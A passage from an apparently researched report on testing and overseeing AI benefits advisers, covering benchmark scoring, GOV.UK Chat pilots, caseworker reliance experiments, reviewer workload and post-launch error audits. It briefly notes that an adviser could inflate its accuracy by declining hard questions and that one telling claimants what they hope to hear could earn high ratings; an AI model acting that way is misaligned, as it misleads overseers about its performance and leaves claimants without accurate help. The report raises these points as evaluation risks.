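A score of about 77% measures the points earned across all the answers, not the share of answers that were right. The archived page wrongly says that a model with 71.7% gives incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time. If ten answers have ten required points each, a total score of 70% could mean that every answer lacks three points, or that seven are perfect and three are useless. Advisers with these two results would do very different amounts of harm.

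The AI judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with the specialists on 100 of 124 points, or 80.6%. It was too strict on 15 points and too lenient on seven, so the published scores may be slightly low. But those seven were among only about 40 points that the specialists had marked as failed, so an owner who relied on such a judge to find serious errors could miss about one in six.

A public service also should not be expected to match the leading score because it has to answer much faster. Claude Opus 5 took about 30 minutes and cost $3.95 per scenario, while GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer. The service's owner should test the exact version that claimants will use, with the same model, documents and time limit.

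A purpose-built adviser could also do better than a general model. Vals AI found that every model struggled when the answer depended on local office procedures that the public cannot look up, such as how to rebook a missed interview. An agency can give its own adviser those procedures.

#### Small groups of questions

Vals AI also reports scores by subject. The models did badly on fraud, averaging 41.5%, but there were only six fraud questions, so one unusually easy or hard question could move the average by up to 17 points.

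Averages for such small groups of questions are unstable, as a comparison of the test's two versions shows. The average for the two questions on certification periods (how long an approval lasts) rose from 66.7% to 86.1%, while the average for the 43 questions on income rose only from 53.7% to 54.8%. The fraud result is a good reason to write more fraud questions, but it isn't reliable enough for deciding whether an adviser can handle them.

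### British tests

The Government Digital Service raised GOV.UK Chat's accuracy from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% before launch. Specialists and automated tools assessed the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the failed answers dealt with only part of the question. The team reviewed 1,084 answers in its web pilot and the answers to 1,338 questions in its app pilot, which are large samples for this kind of work.

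People asked about 15,000 questions between the quiet opening in March and the official launch in May. At 90% accuracy, about 1,500 of the answers would have been below standard. Most of those may have been harmless. If one in 20 contained a serious error, 75 answers could have harmed the people who received them, and if one in five did, 300 could have. The 90% figure doesn't separate serious errors from minor omissions, so it can't show which estimate is closer.

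GOV.UK Chat also answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only those it answered, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions received a fully accurate answer. Declining is sometimes right, but an adviser can also raise its accuracy by declining difficult questions, so an owner should publish both the accuracy rate and the share of questions answered.

#### One answer about winter fuel

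The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes in Britain, asked GOV.UK Chat some common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) praises a full and correct answer about tax on bank interest. It also reports a clear error, in which the chatbot said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value.

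A third answer is harder to mark as right or wrong. Pensioners in Britain can get a winter fuel payment, but those with a total taxable income over £35,000 have to pay it back through the tax system. LITRG asked the chatbot whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to return the payment, without mentioning any other income. The chatbot said no. That was right if the pension was the person's only income, but wrong if they also received, for example, £3,000 a year in taxable rent, which would bring their total to £36,000.

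Later in the answer, the chatbot suggested checking whether the person's income was over the threshold and linked to the right page. But someone who read only the first line could get an unexpected bill, so a specialist should mark this as a serious error. A marker who gave one point each for the threshold, the suggestion to check and the link might instead award full marks. To fix the error, the chatbot should ask "Do you have any other income?" before answering.

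LITRG thought the chatbot was less than 90% accurate on tax, but noted that its own sample was much smaller and covered only tax. LITRG gave no score, so its test is most useful as a source of questions for a larger test.

#### 22,000 questions written by a model

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) comes from the Open Data Institute (ODI), a research organisation in London. The researchers had a language model write 22,066 questions and expected answers from 2,781 pages of GOV.UK, imitating the style of online forums. Three people checked a sample of 100. The researchers then tested 11 general models, seven on 7,355 questions and four on a sample of 500.

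Software split each response into separate claims and checked them against the facts in the expected answer. The score combines two measures:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the response

recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the expected answer (at most 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer contains six facts. A response with six supported claims and six others that are true but not in the expected answer has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so the extra information lowers its score to 0.67. A response whose six supported claims cover only three of the facts scores a perfect 1, even if one of the missing facts is the deadline. This method can compare models cheaply, but it can't reliably detect dangerous omissions.

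Average scores for single answers ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. ChatGPT 5.2 had an average of 0.81 but a median of 0.96, so at least half of its answers were nearly perfect and a minority were very bad. If 85 of 100 answers scored 0.95 and the other 15 scored zero, for example, the average would be about 0.81, but for an AI adviser those 15 answers matter more than the average.

Guardian's Allowance is a benefit for people who bring up a child whose parents have died. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that one of OpenAI's smaller models wrongly said it was only for guardians of a child who had died, an error that could have cost someone the benefit.

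In the main test, the models declined to answer fewer than 2% of the questions. The ODI argues that they should admit ignorance more often, because "no advice is better than bad advice". No answer is better than a confident guess about Guardian's Allowance, but the ODI's rule is too simple in general because people who get no answer may give up on claiming money they are owed.

### Why the scores cannot be compared

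| Test | What the testers asked | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefits Bench | 230 SNAP scenarios, with a simulated claimant | Share of required points met | 76.93% for the best model |
| GOV.UK Chat pilots | Questions from volunteers about government services | Share of answers that met every standard | 90% |
| CitizenQuery | 500 to 7,355 questions written by a model | Overlap with an expected answer | 0.75 to 0.87 on average |
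| MyCity, August 2025 | Questions from the chatbot's users | Responses the city judged accurate | 84.8% to 92.7% |

This table does not show that GOV.UK Chat is better than Claude Opus 5. Ten answers that each contain nine of ten required points would score 90% on Public Benefits Bench, but could score zero under GOV.UK Chat's stricter rule, because none is complete. However, GOV.UK Chat's questions may have been easier, because the British volunteers could ask about anything, including simple matters, while the SNAP scenarios concentrate on recurring problems and vary by state.

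To compare two advisers fairly, testers have to ask them the same questions and mark the answers the same way. The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat scored higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. This result is more informative than a comparison across the table, although it comes from the tool's developer.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose an adviser passes every test without a serious error. The owner still can't conclude that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean tests

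95% upper bound on the serious-error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Clean tests | Upper bound | Serious errors this would allow in 15,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 |

Three hundred tests without a serious error therefore cannot rule out a serious error rate of about 1%. If the testers find one serious error in the 300, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 1.6%.

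The formula assumes that the testers drew the questions at random from those that claimants ask. Asking one question 300 times shows little more than whether the adviser answers that question consistently. The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they miss one in six, as the AI judge might, the upper bound on the serious error rate after 300 clean tests is about 1.2%.

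A random sample will contain few letters about fraud, because few people receive them. The owner should add a separate set of high-risk questions and report its results separately. That set also needs to be large. In the study of breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 made major safety errors in 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. With 50 cases for each model, these differences could have been due to chance.

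#### A sample for each group

A good overall result can hide a bad one for a particular group. Suppose that 10% of an adviser's users write in Spanish, and that the rate of serious errors is 1% in English and 8% in Spanish. The overall rate is then 1.7%, much closer to the English rate. A random sample of 300 questions would include only about 30 in Spanish. The adviser would have roughly an 8% chance of answering all 30 without a serious error, and even then the upper bound on the rate of serious errors in Spanish would be 10%.

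HMRC's Child Benefit pilot missed its problem in Northern Ireland because it included too few families from there. An AI benefits adviser needs a separate test sample for each language it offers and for each large group with its own rules, such as students, self-employed people, immigrants and disabled people. Translating the English questions is not enough, because people who write in another language or dialect may leave out different facts.

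This testing is expensive. Ten groups with 300 conversations each make 3,000 conversations, which would take a specialist 750 hours to mark at 15 minutes each. An owner who can't afford that could launch for the groups it has tested and add others later. However, members of the excluded groups may turn to a general chatbot that nobody has tested on their questions. A sensible compromise is to give them official text and a way to reach a human adviser until their sample is complete.

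### Tests with real people

An adviser can pass all these tests and still fail the people who use it. The best evidence comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

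When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

In the live chats, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, many people did not use it. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were right, and people could not tell which ones.

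Both problems are likely to arise with benefits. A claimant may not mention a lodger because they don't see why it matters, or may read four possible exemptions and choose the wrong one. The study's results do not directly predict how claimants would fare, however. Its three models are old, and newer ones generate better questions. The participants were also describing an invented illness, while claimants know their own circumstances.

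Other trials had more encouraging results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people without expertise did better on biology tasks with AI than without it, although on many of the tests they still did worse than the AI alone. The design of the conversation can also help. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which was offered to 5,960 US adults, compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an assistant that led people through set steps before a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and the people who had them more often felt prepared. The study did not measure whether their appointments went better.

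#### Simulated users are too easy

Testing with people is slow, so developers often have a language model play the user, as Vals AI does. Its simulated claimant followed instructions with 99.89% fidelity, but that figure measures only how well the model kept to its script. Real claimants, who have no script, may forget, misunderstand or lose patience.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and seldom showed frustration or ambiguity, and the assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least realistic for speakers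 of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an owner who relied on them could get the most misleading results for groups that already have trouble getting help.

When Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with simulated patients, the models did better than they had with people, and the results were only weakly related to those of the real participants. Simulated users can't show that an adviser is ready for the public, but they can cheaply reveal obvious faults, such as never asking about other members of the household.

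#### Measure what people decide

Asking users whether they liked the adviser can't replace checking what they do. In a survey of GOV.UK Chat's app users, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied, corresponding to 33 and 29 of the 45 people whose responses the team analysed. Even a much larger survey would be weak evidence of accuracy, because users may be satisfied with a convincing wrong answer.

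*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found a similar gap in an experiment about charitable donations. Participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. They also rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative. An adviser that tells claimants what they hope to hear could therefore get high ratings.

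A better trial would recruit people who claim benefits or might soon do so, including some who speak little English or have little experience with computers. Testers would give half of them the adviser and let the other half use whatever they normally use, such as the official website or a search engine. Each person would then say whether they would apply, what they would report and by what date, and a specialist would check those decisions. The specialist should correct any mistakes before the participants leave, so that nobody acts on untested advice about a real claim.

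Such a trial needs more people than most usability studies. If 60% of people make the right decision without the adviser, testers need about 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 70% with it. Caseworkers need a separate trial, because their training affects which mistakes they notice.

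## Using human reviewers

Owners often put a person between the AI adviser and the claimant to catch errors that remain after testing. A charity caseworker may read each answer before passing it on, or a supervisor may have to approve it. This protects claimants only if the reviewer recognises wrong answers and has the time and authority to correct them. Michigan's investigators let through thousands of false fraud findings.

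Which errors reviewers can catch depends on what they know. A caseworker who has met the client may notice that an answer ignores the client's lodger, but a supervisor who sees only the typed question can't. Neither will notice an outdated rule if they learned it from the same outdated guidance the AI used.

A client may also trust a wrong AI answer more when it comes from a caseworker. In a poll reported in AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), 47% of UK adults said they would follow a free advice service if an AI tool contradicted it, and 12% said they would follow the AI tool.

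Reviewers make two kinds of mistake. *Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong answer from the AI, and *under-reliance* means rejecting a right one.

### An experiment with 125 caseworkers

The best evidence on both comes from Los Angeles. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from charities that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California. The questions were difficult because the researchers based them on mistakes that agency staff make. Random guessing would score 20% to 25%.

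Of the caseworkers, 31 worked alone and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The suggestions came from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the researchers chose in advance which ones to show, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100%. For wrong suggestions, they used the most plausible wrong answers the models had produced.

| Accuracy of suggestions | Caseworkers | Average score |
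|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% |

The best suggestions raised caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points, but only three of those points came from moving from the middle group to the top one. Caseworkers began to score lower than the chatbot once the chatbot's accuracy reached about 80%, and the gap was widest above 90%. The researchers call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, even caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions scored just 65%.

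The researchers measured the harm from wrong suggestions on the 35 questions for which they had a plausible wrong one. Caseworkers working alone got 38% of these right, and those who saw a wrong suggestion got 18.5%. The drop was largest on easy questions, where caseworkers got 75% right alone and a wrong suggestion cut that by about two-thirds. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that knowing a subject does not reliably protect people from a convincing mistake about it.

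The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the accuracy they perceived and the chatbot's actual accuracy was 0.04, which means there was almost no linear relationship. They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and they agreed with poor chatbots about as often as with good ones. Years of experience made little difference to their scores. An owner therefore can't rely on caseworkers to report that an adviser has become less accurate.

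The experiment has several limits:

- Real clients do not offer a choice of four or five answers. Nava's chatbot for caseworkers got 85% of 89 multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% when it had to answer the same questions in its own words.
- The questions covered one programme in one state.
- About 37% of participants failed a check that they were reading the instructions carefully. The main results include them because the researchers thought that distraction was realistic. The results without them point the same way.
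- The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, and a typical question took 37 or 38 seconds, with or without a suggestion.

The last limit matters most here, because a reviewer's best way of finding a mistake is to check the manual. The experiment tested how well caseworkers judge an answer quickly from memory, not how well they would do with the rule in front of them and ten minutes to read it.

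### Would clients do better without the caseworker?

On the 35 questions, caseworkers were right 72.9% of the time after a correct suggestion and 18.5% after a wrong one. If they used an assistant that was 90% accurate, their expected score would be

0.9 × 72.9% + 0.1 × 18.5% ≈ 67%

This is far above the 38% they scored alone, but also far below the 90% they would get by copying every suggestion. For 100 questions, the numbers work out like this:

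| Assistant's suggestion | Caseworker right | Caseworker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90 correct | 66 | 24 |
| 10 wrong | 2 | 8 |

The caseworkers avoid two of the assistant's ten mistakes but make 24 of their own. On these figures, an owner who cared only about the score would either remove the caseworkers or tell them to copy the assistant.

That conclusion does not carry over easily to real advice. The test supplied the relevant facts, which real clients often leave out, so the assistant could do much worse without a caseworker to ask for them. It might also score below 90% on these questions, because the researchers could use only questions that a model had got wrong at least once.

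The score also counts all mistakes equally. Review could still be worthwhile if the two mistakes the caseworkers avoid would each have cost someone a year of benefit and most of the 24 they add are trivial. But the avoided mistakes would have to be more than ten times as harmful on average as the added ones, and the experiment gives no reason to think that caseworkers are best at catching the worst mistakes.

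People using a model also did worse than the model alone in Bean and colleagues' medical study. An owner who wants to justify using a human reviewer should therefore test the AI adviser alone, the caseworker alone and the two together on the same cases, and count serious errors separately.

By the same arithmetic, caseworkers would gain from any assistant that was right more than about 36% of the time on the 35 questions as a whole, because they did so badly alone. On the easy questions, the assistant would have to be right a little over 80% of the time to help. A mediocre assistant can therefore help with unfamiliar rules but mislead caseworkers about rules they already know.

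### Warnings, confidence scores and quotations

Developers could try to help reviewers by changing what appears on their screens, but there is little evidence that this works. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier research in which warnings about a system's limits had little effect. Warnings can also make people doubt correct answers, which would make under-reliance worse.

Confidence scores can help reviewers decide which answers to check. If developers have calibrated the scores well, about 80% of the answers marked "80%" are right, and a reviewer can concentrate on answers with low scores. This does little for accuracy when people and models tend to make the same mistakes. A model may give a high score to an answer that misreads an exemption, and the caseworker may confidently misread it the same way.

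Verbatim quotations from the policy manual seem more promising because the caseworker can check the answer against them. But someone who spends 37 seconds on a question may not read the quotation. The evidence so far is that citations raise people's trust, which is useful only if the answer is right. Gosciak and colleagues are now studying whether citations also make caseworkers more accurate.

Caseworkers could also write down their own answer before they see the AI's. This might prevent some of the harm on easy questions, which most people answer correctly on their own, but it takes longer, and the Los Angeles experiment did not test it.

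### Officials who improved the AI's drafts

Reviewers did better in a trial at Colorado's unemployment agency. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied eight adjudicators, the officials who decide claims. Whether people who quit a job qualify for benefits depends on why they left, so adjudicators often have to send further questions to the claimant or the former employer. The researchers built a tool that suggests topics and drafts the questions. Checking its drafts is similar to checking an adviser's answers, though the tool does not give advice.

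The researchers took 200 past claims and gave each to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. The adjudicators switched between the two conditions from week to week and produced 788 drafts. Six senior staff then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight adjudicators found the tool useful. However, it saved them an average of only four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance, and the senior staff did not clearly prefer the drafts written with it. Adjudicators asked slightly more questions when they used the tool, 4.3 on average instead of 3.8. Two adjudicators who said the tool often found topics they would have missed improved most clearly. Their unaided drafts had been weaker than their colleagues', but the drafts they wrote with the tool were as good.

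The adjudicators used 22% of the AI's drafts unchanged, discarded 1% and edited the rest. The senior staff strongly preferred the edited drafts to the originals, so human review improved the result here. Magesh and colleagues found no sign of over-reliance or under-reliance. But unlike the Los Angeles researchers, they did not plant faulty drafts, so the trial can't show how many serious mistakes the adjudicators would have caught.

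The reviewers' circumstances can explain the different results. The Colorado officials specialised in one benefit, had the whole claim in front of them and were under no pressure from a backlog. The Los Angeles caseworkers help clients with a dozen or more programmes and had to answer from memory.

The Colorado trial also shows why a pilot needs a control group. In 90 comparisons, the senior staff preferred the AI's unedited drafts 54% of the time and the questions the agency had originally sent 31% of the time. They also preferred questions written by adjudicators without the tool to the original ones, by 56% to 26%, perhaps because these adjudicators had more time, were unusually skilled or knew they were being studied. Without that second comparison, an agency would have concluded that the tool improved quality.

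### Assistants in charities' daily work

Caseworkers might not use an assistant. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used it. They entered an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time.

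According to Nava, some caseworkers forgot about the chatbot because they seldom needed it, and some felt they already knew the answer. Others worried that the chatbot's rules were out of date and wanted to see when each answer was last updated. The pilot was inconclusive about whether the chatbot made their work easier. The 40% improvement in accuracy reported in the evaluation comes from the experiment with 125 caseworkers, not the pilot, so it isn't evidence of better advice in daily work.

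Citizens Advice, a network of local charities in England and Wales, began with much closer supervision. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how its assistant, Caddy, worked in a pilot at six offices:

1. An adviser typed in a question about a client's case.
2. Caddy drafted an answer from GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance.
3. A supervisor edited the draft if necessary, then approved or rejected it.
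4. The adviser received the approved answer and explained it to the client.

Supervisors approved 80% of the drafts. Stanford Law School treats this as the share that were correct, but supervisors can approve mistakes. *Caddy*, the British government's summary of a randomised trial, describes the same 80% as good enough to pass on without revision. It also reports that answers reached advisers in about four minutes, including the check, down from about ten before Caddy. Advisers with access to Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice, though the Los Angeles results are a reason not to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy.

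Supervisors became a bottleneck during the pilot, and some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves. Citizens Advice considered allowing this for experienced advisers. A later government page, *Building better frontline services*, reports that more than 40 offices use Caddy, which sends answers for human checks "when needed". Citizens Advice seems to have moved from checking every answer to checking some of them as the service grew, so it matters who decides when a check is needed.

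*Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, from the British debt charity Money Advice Trust, covers two pilots in which AI drafted more than 500 letters summarising the advice clients had received. Over 45% were ready to send, another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing, and the rest, up to 8%, needed more work or were unusable. The charity's *CoA AI presentation* (2026) concludes that the tool will still need some human oversight in live use.

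### Choosing what to review

Reviewing answers takes staff away from clients. AdviceUK, which supports independent advice charities, surveyed its members in 2026, and 51% of respondents had turned people away in the past year because they lacked capacity. The average service needs three more advisers to meet demand, according to Legal Futures' *Advice agencies call for national strategies to tackle “workforce crisis”*. An owner therefore has to decide which answers most need review.

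Suppose an adviser gives 300 answers a day, about the same rate as GOV.UK Chat in its first seven weeks, and each reviewer works seven and a half hours a day. The table compares three arrangements, using illustrative figures for the number and length of checks.

| | Approve every answer | Review high-risk answers | Escalate to an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the check | Nobody, it is automatic | A fixed list of subjects | A caseworker or claimant who wants help |
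| Checks a day | 300 | 60 | 15 |
| Time per check | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Full-time reviewers | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Authority needed | To rewrite an answer or hold it back | To do the same, and to stop the adviser answering on a subject | To overrule the adviser and take the case up with the agency |
| Signs of a formality | Approval within seconds and hardly any edits | Fewer answers reach reviewers although the questions have not changed | Few requests, or replies that repeat the AI's answer |

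These figures allow nothing for holidays, busy hours or questions that arrive at night, so a real service would need more people.

#### Approving every answer

Having people check every answer before it is sent suits a charity with trainee advisers, or the first weeks of a new service, because the reviewers see every kind of mistake. It is hard to sustain. Most answers will be right, so reviewers get used to approving them, and three minutes is too short to check a complicated rule. The claimant also has to wait, so a public adviser loses much of the benefit of instant replies.

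#### Reviewing high-risk answers

Reviewers with fewer answers to check have time to open the manual or ask for a missing fact, but nobody checks a dangerous answer that isn't selected for review. The owner should therefore choose subjects by how much a claimant could lose, and include every answer that tells someone they don't qualify. The owner shouldn't choose by difficulty, because wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions in Los Angeles.

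Leaving the choice to the AI is also risky. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested language tools, including Llama 3.1, on case notes from a Canadian child welfare agency. The tools could help track routine progress but missed the cases that needed a social worker's judgement, which were the ones staff most wanted help with. Newer models may do better, but an owner would need to test that.

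*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates how many states and territories would reach a target for reducing payment errors if staff checked cases flagged by AI. When the AI flags 60% of the errors it could detect instead of all of them, the number falls from 21 to 17 if staff check only flagged cases, but from 27 to 25 if they also carry out ordinary reviews. In the simulation, ordinary reviews therefore reduced the effect of errors the AI missed. The simulation concerns payments, not advice, but random audits of an AI adviser's unflagged answers could help in the same way.

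#### Escalating to an expert

Escalation to an expert uses the fewest staff and gives each case the most attention. It works well when the caseworker notices a problem, such as two official pages that disagree. But it can't be the only safeguard, because people don't ask for help with a wrong answer they believe. The expert also has to reply before the claimant's deadline.

An expert at a charity can correct the advice but can't decide the claim. Even a US agency may be unsure who is allowed to do what. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) explains that federal rules reserve benefits decisions for civil servants but give contradictory guidance on how far software may take part. An agency should settle in advance which official can act on a reviewer's correction. Otherwise its reviewers could be like the Arkansas nurses, who could see that a result was wrong but had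 no power to change it.

#### A practical order

A new service could begin by having reviewers approve every answer for a few weeks and record what they change. The owner can use that record, and the possible loss from each mistake, to draw up the high-risk list. Reviewers can then concentrate on the list, and escalation should be available from the first day. Reviewers always need direct access to someone who can stop the adviser answering on a subject. Robodebt's compliance officers noticed that debts lacked proof, but their managers dismissed the warnings.

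### Checking the reviewers

A high approval rate may mean that the adviser is good or that nobody is reading its answers, and test results can help show which. If tests show that 10 in every 100 answers are wrong and supervisors approve 99 unchanged, at least nine of the ten wrong answers are getting through. A rise in unchanged approvals at busy times also suggests that supervisors are checking less carefully, because the answers probably haven't improved.

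A more direct method borrows the design of the Los Angeles experiment. The owner slips known wrong answers into the reviewers' queue, counts how many they stop, and makes sure none reaches a claimant. The wrong answers should include plausible mistakes on easy subjects. If reviewers miss most of the wrong answers, the owner should give them more time, fewer answers to review or better access to the rules before adding another layer of approval.

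Managers may also use any time the AI saves to take on more clients. Baljit Badesha, director of the charity Nucleus Legal Advice, described this risk in the Child Poverty Action Group's webinar *Understanding the impact of AI in the advice sector*. When AI began writing up calls, the charity's phone volunteers could take so many more calls that the charity changed its procedures to prevent burnout.

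Reviewers' skills may decline too. Lindsey Poole, director of the Advice Services Alliance, said in the same webinar that advisers think a case through as they write their notes, and that supervisors read those notes to see who needs training. AI-written notes could weaken both the thinking and the supervision. Dal Warburton of AdviceUK replied that a transcript can show a supervisor what happened in an interview, which advisers often tidy up in their own notes. Both effects are plausible, but neither speaker had measurements. An owner can watch for a decline by having reviewers answer a few questions each month without the AI and comparing their scores over time.

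## Finding errors after launch

An AI adviser that was accurate at launch can start giving wrong answers when a legislature changes a rule, an editor rewrites a guidance page, or a supplier replaces the model. The owner has to look for these errors, because few people who receive them will report them.

### Why complaints miss most errors

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses or cuts payments to 10,000 people. If 5% of them challenge the decision and 60% of those win (figures chosen for illustration), then

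errors that come to light = 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 300

The other 9,700 errors, or 97%, stay hidden. The agency can't work out the total number of errors from the 300 successful challenges, because it doesn't know what share of wronged people challenge. If 10% had challenged, the same 300 would have meant 5,000 errors instead of 10,000.

Real challenge rates are also low. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions pays Personal Independence Payment to people with a long-term illness or disability. Between 2021 and 2025, it made 3.6 million initial decisions after an assessment. According to the department's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), claimants asked for an internal review of 20% of these decisions and appealed against 7%. They won 65% of the appeals that reached a hearing, and these wins overturned 3% of all the initial decisions. Many of the people who didn't challenge had received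 what they asked for, so these figures don't show how many errors remain. But only about a third of completed internal reviews led to an appeal, even though claimants won most of the appeals that were heard.

The figures for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US health programme for older and disabled people, cover only refusals. In 2024, its insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health research organisation KFF, reports that patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals and that 80.7% of the appeals at least partly succeeded. Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 refusals. If only one in ten of the 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed against was wrong, about 360,000 errors went undetected, almost as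 many as appeals revealed. A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake, because some appeals succeed when a doctor supplies a missing document.

The share of refusals that people appeal also varies by insurer. People appealed 19.9% of refusals by CVS but only 1.6% of those by Kaiser, which doesn't show that CVS made twelve times as many mistakes. In the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces, consumers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, according to Axios' *ACA insurers deny 20% of claims* (2025).

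Wrong advice probably leads to even fewer complaints than wrong decisions, because the person first has to realise that the advice was wrong. But a single complaint can reveal a fault that affects many people, so whenever one proves right, the owner should search the logs for the same fault. Under Robodebt, Australia's Human Services department corrected the debts that tribunals rejected and ignored the rest.

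### Random case reviews in SNAP

SNAP has a system for finding errors that nobody has reported. Each month, every state draws a random sample of households that receive the benefit. Auditors re-examine each file, interview the household again, collect new evidence and work out what the payment should have been. Together, states review about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, rechecks about half of them, according to the FOX 5 New York news report *USDA*.

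The main result is the payment error rate:

payment error rate = (dollars overpaid + dollars underpaid) ÷ total dollars paid

The payment error rate adds underpayments to overpayments rather than subtracting them. USDA (2026) put the national rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments.

The owner of an AI adviser can copy several features of this system. The sample doesn't depend on anyone complaining, the interview can reveal facts that are missing from the file, and a second body checks the first one's work. The definition of an error is also set in advance. Small differences don't count as errors, and USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025) set the limit at $58 in August 2025, before that fiscal year began.

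The limit affects the results. According to *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?*, a personal website about SNAP data, USDA once cited a cut in the limit from $50 to $37 as a key reason for a rise in the error rate. The website also reports that some states deliberately misreported cases to lower their rates.

The payment error rate also leaves out people a state wrongly turned away, because they receive no payment. States review a separate sample of refusals, but the results don't count towards the rate. An audit of an AI adviser should include people it told not to apply, questions it declined and conversations that users abandoned.

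### A monitoring routine

| Check | When | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit of random conversations | Monthly | Faults nobody expected | Rare faults |
| Extra audit of high-risk topics | Monthly | Costly mistakes on subjects few people ask about | Faults in other topics |
| Replay of a fixed question set | After every change to a rule, guidance page, model or instruction | Answers that the change has broken | Questions outside the set |
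| Repeated asking | With each replay, and weekly for high-risk questions | Unstable answers | Errors that are the same every time |
| Follow-up with users | About six weeks after the conversation | Lost payments, missed deadlines and misunderstood answers | People who don't reply |

#### How much a random audit can find

Suppose one fault affects 0.5% of answers. If experts check 400 answers chosen at random,

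chance of including at least one faulty answer = 1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The sample would contain two faulty answers on average, but the reviewer still has to recognise the fault. The last column shows the chance of finding the fault if reviewers notice only half of the faulty answers they read.

| Share of answers affected | At least one in the sample | At least one noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | 18% |
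| 0.5% | 87% | 63% |
| 2% | Over 99% | 98% |

If an adviser gives 9,000 answers a month, about the rate of GOV.UK Chat in its first weeks, a fault that affects 0.5% of answers would give 45 people a wrong answer each month. Checking 400 answers a month would take reviewers 100 hours, at 15 minutes each. If they noticed half the faulty answers they checked, they would have about a 95% chance of finding the fault within three months, by which time about 135 people would have received a wrong answer. Because these reviewers would miss half the faulty answers, better reviewers would help more than a slightly larger sample.

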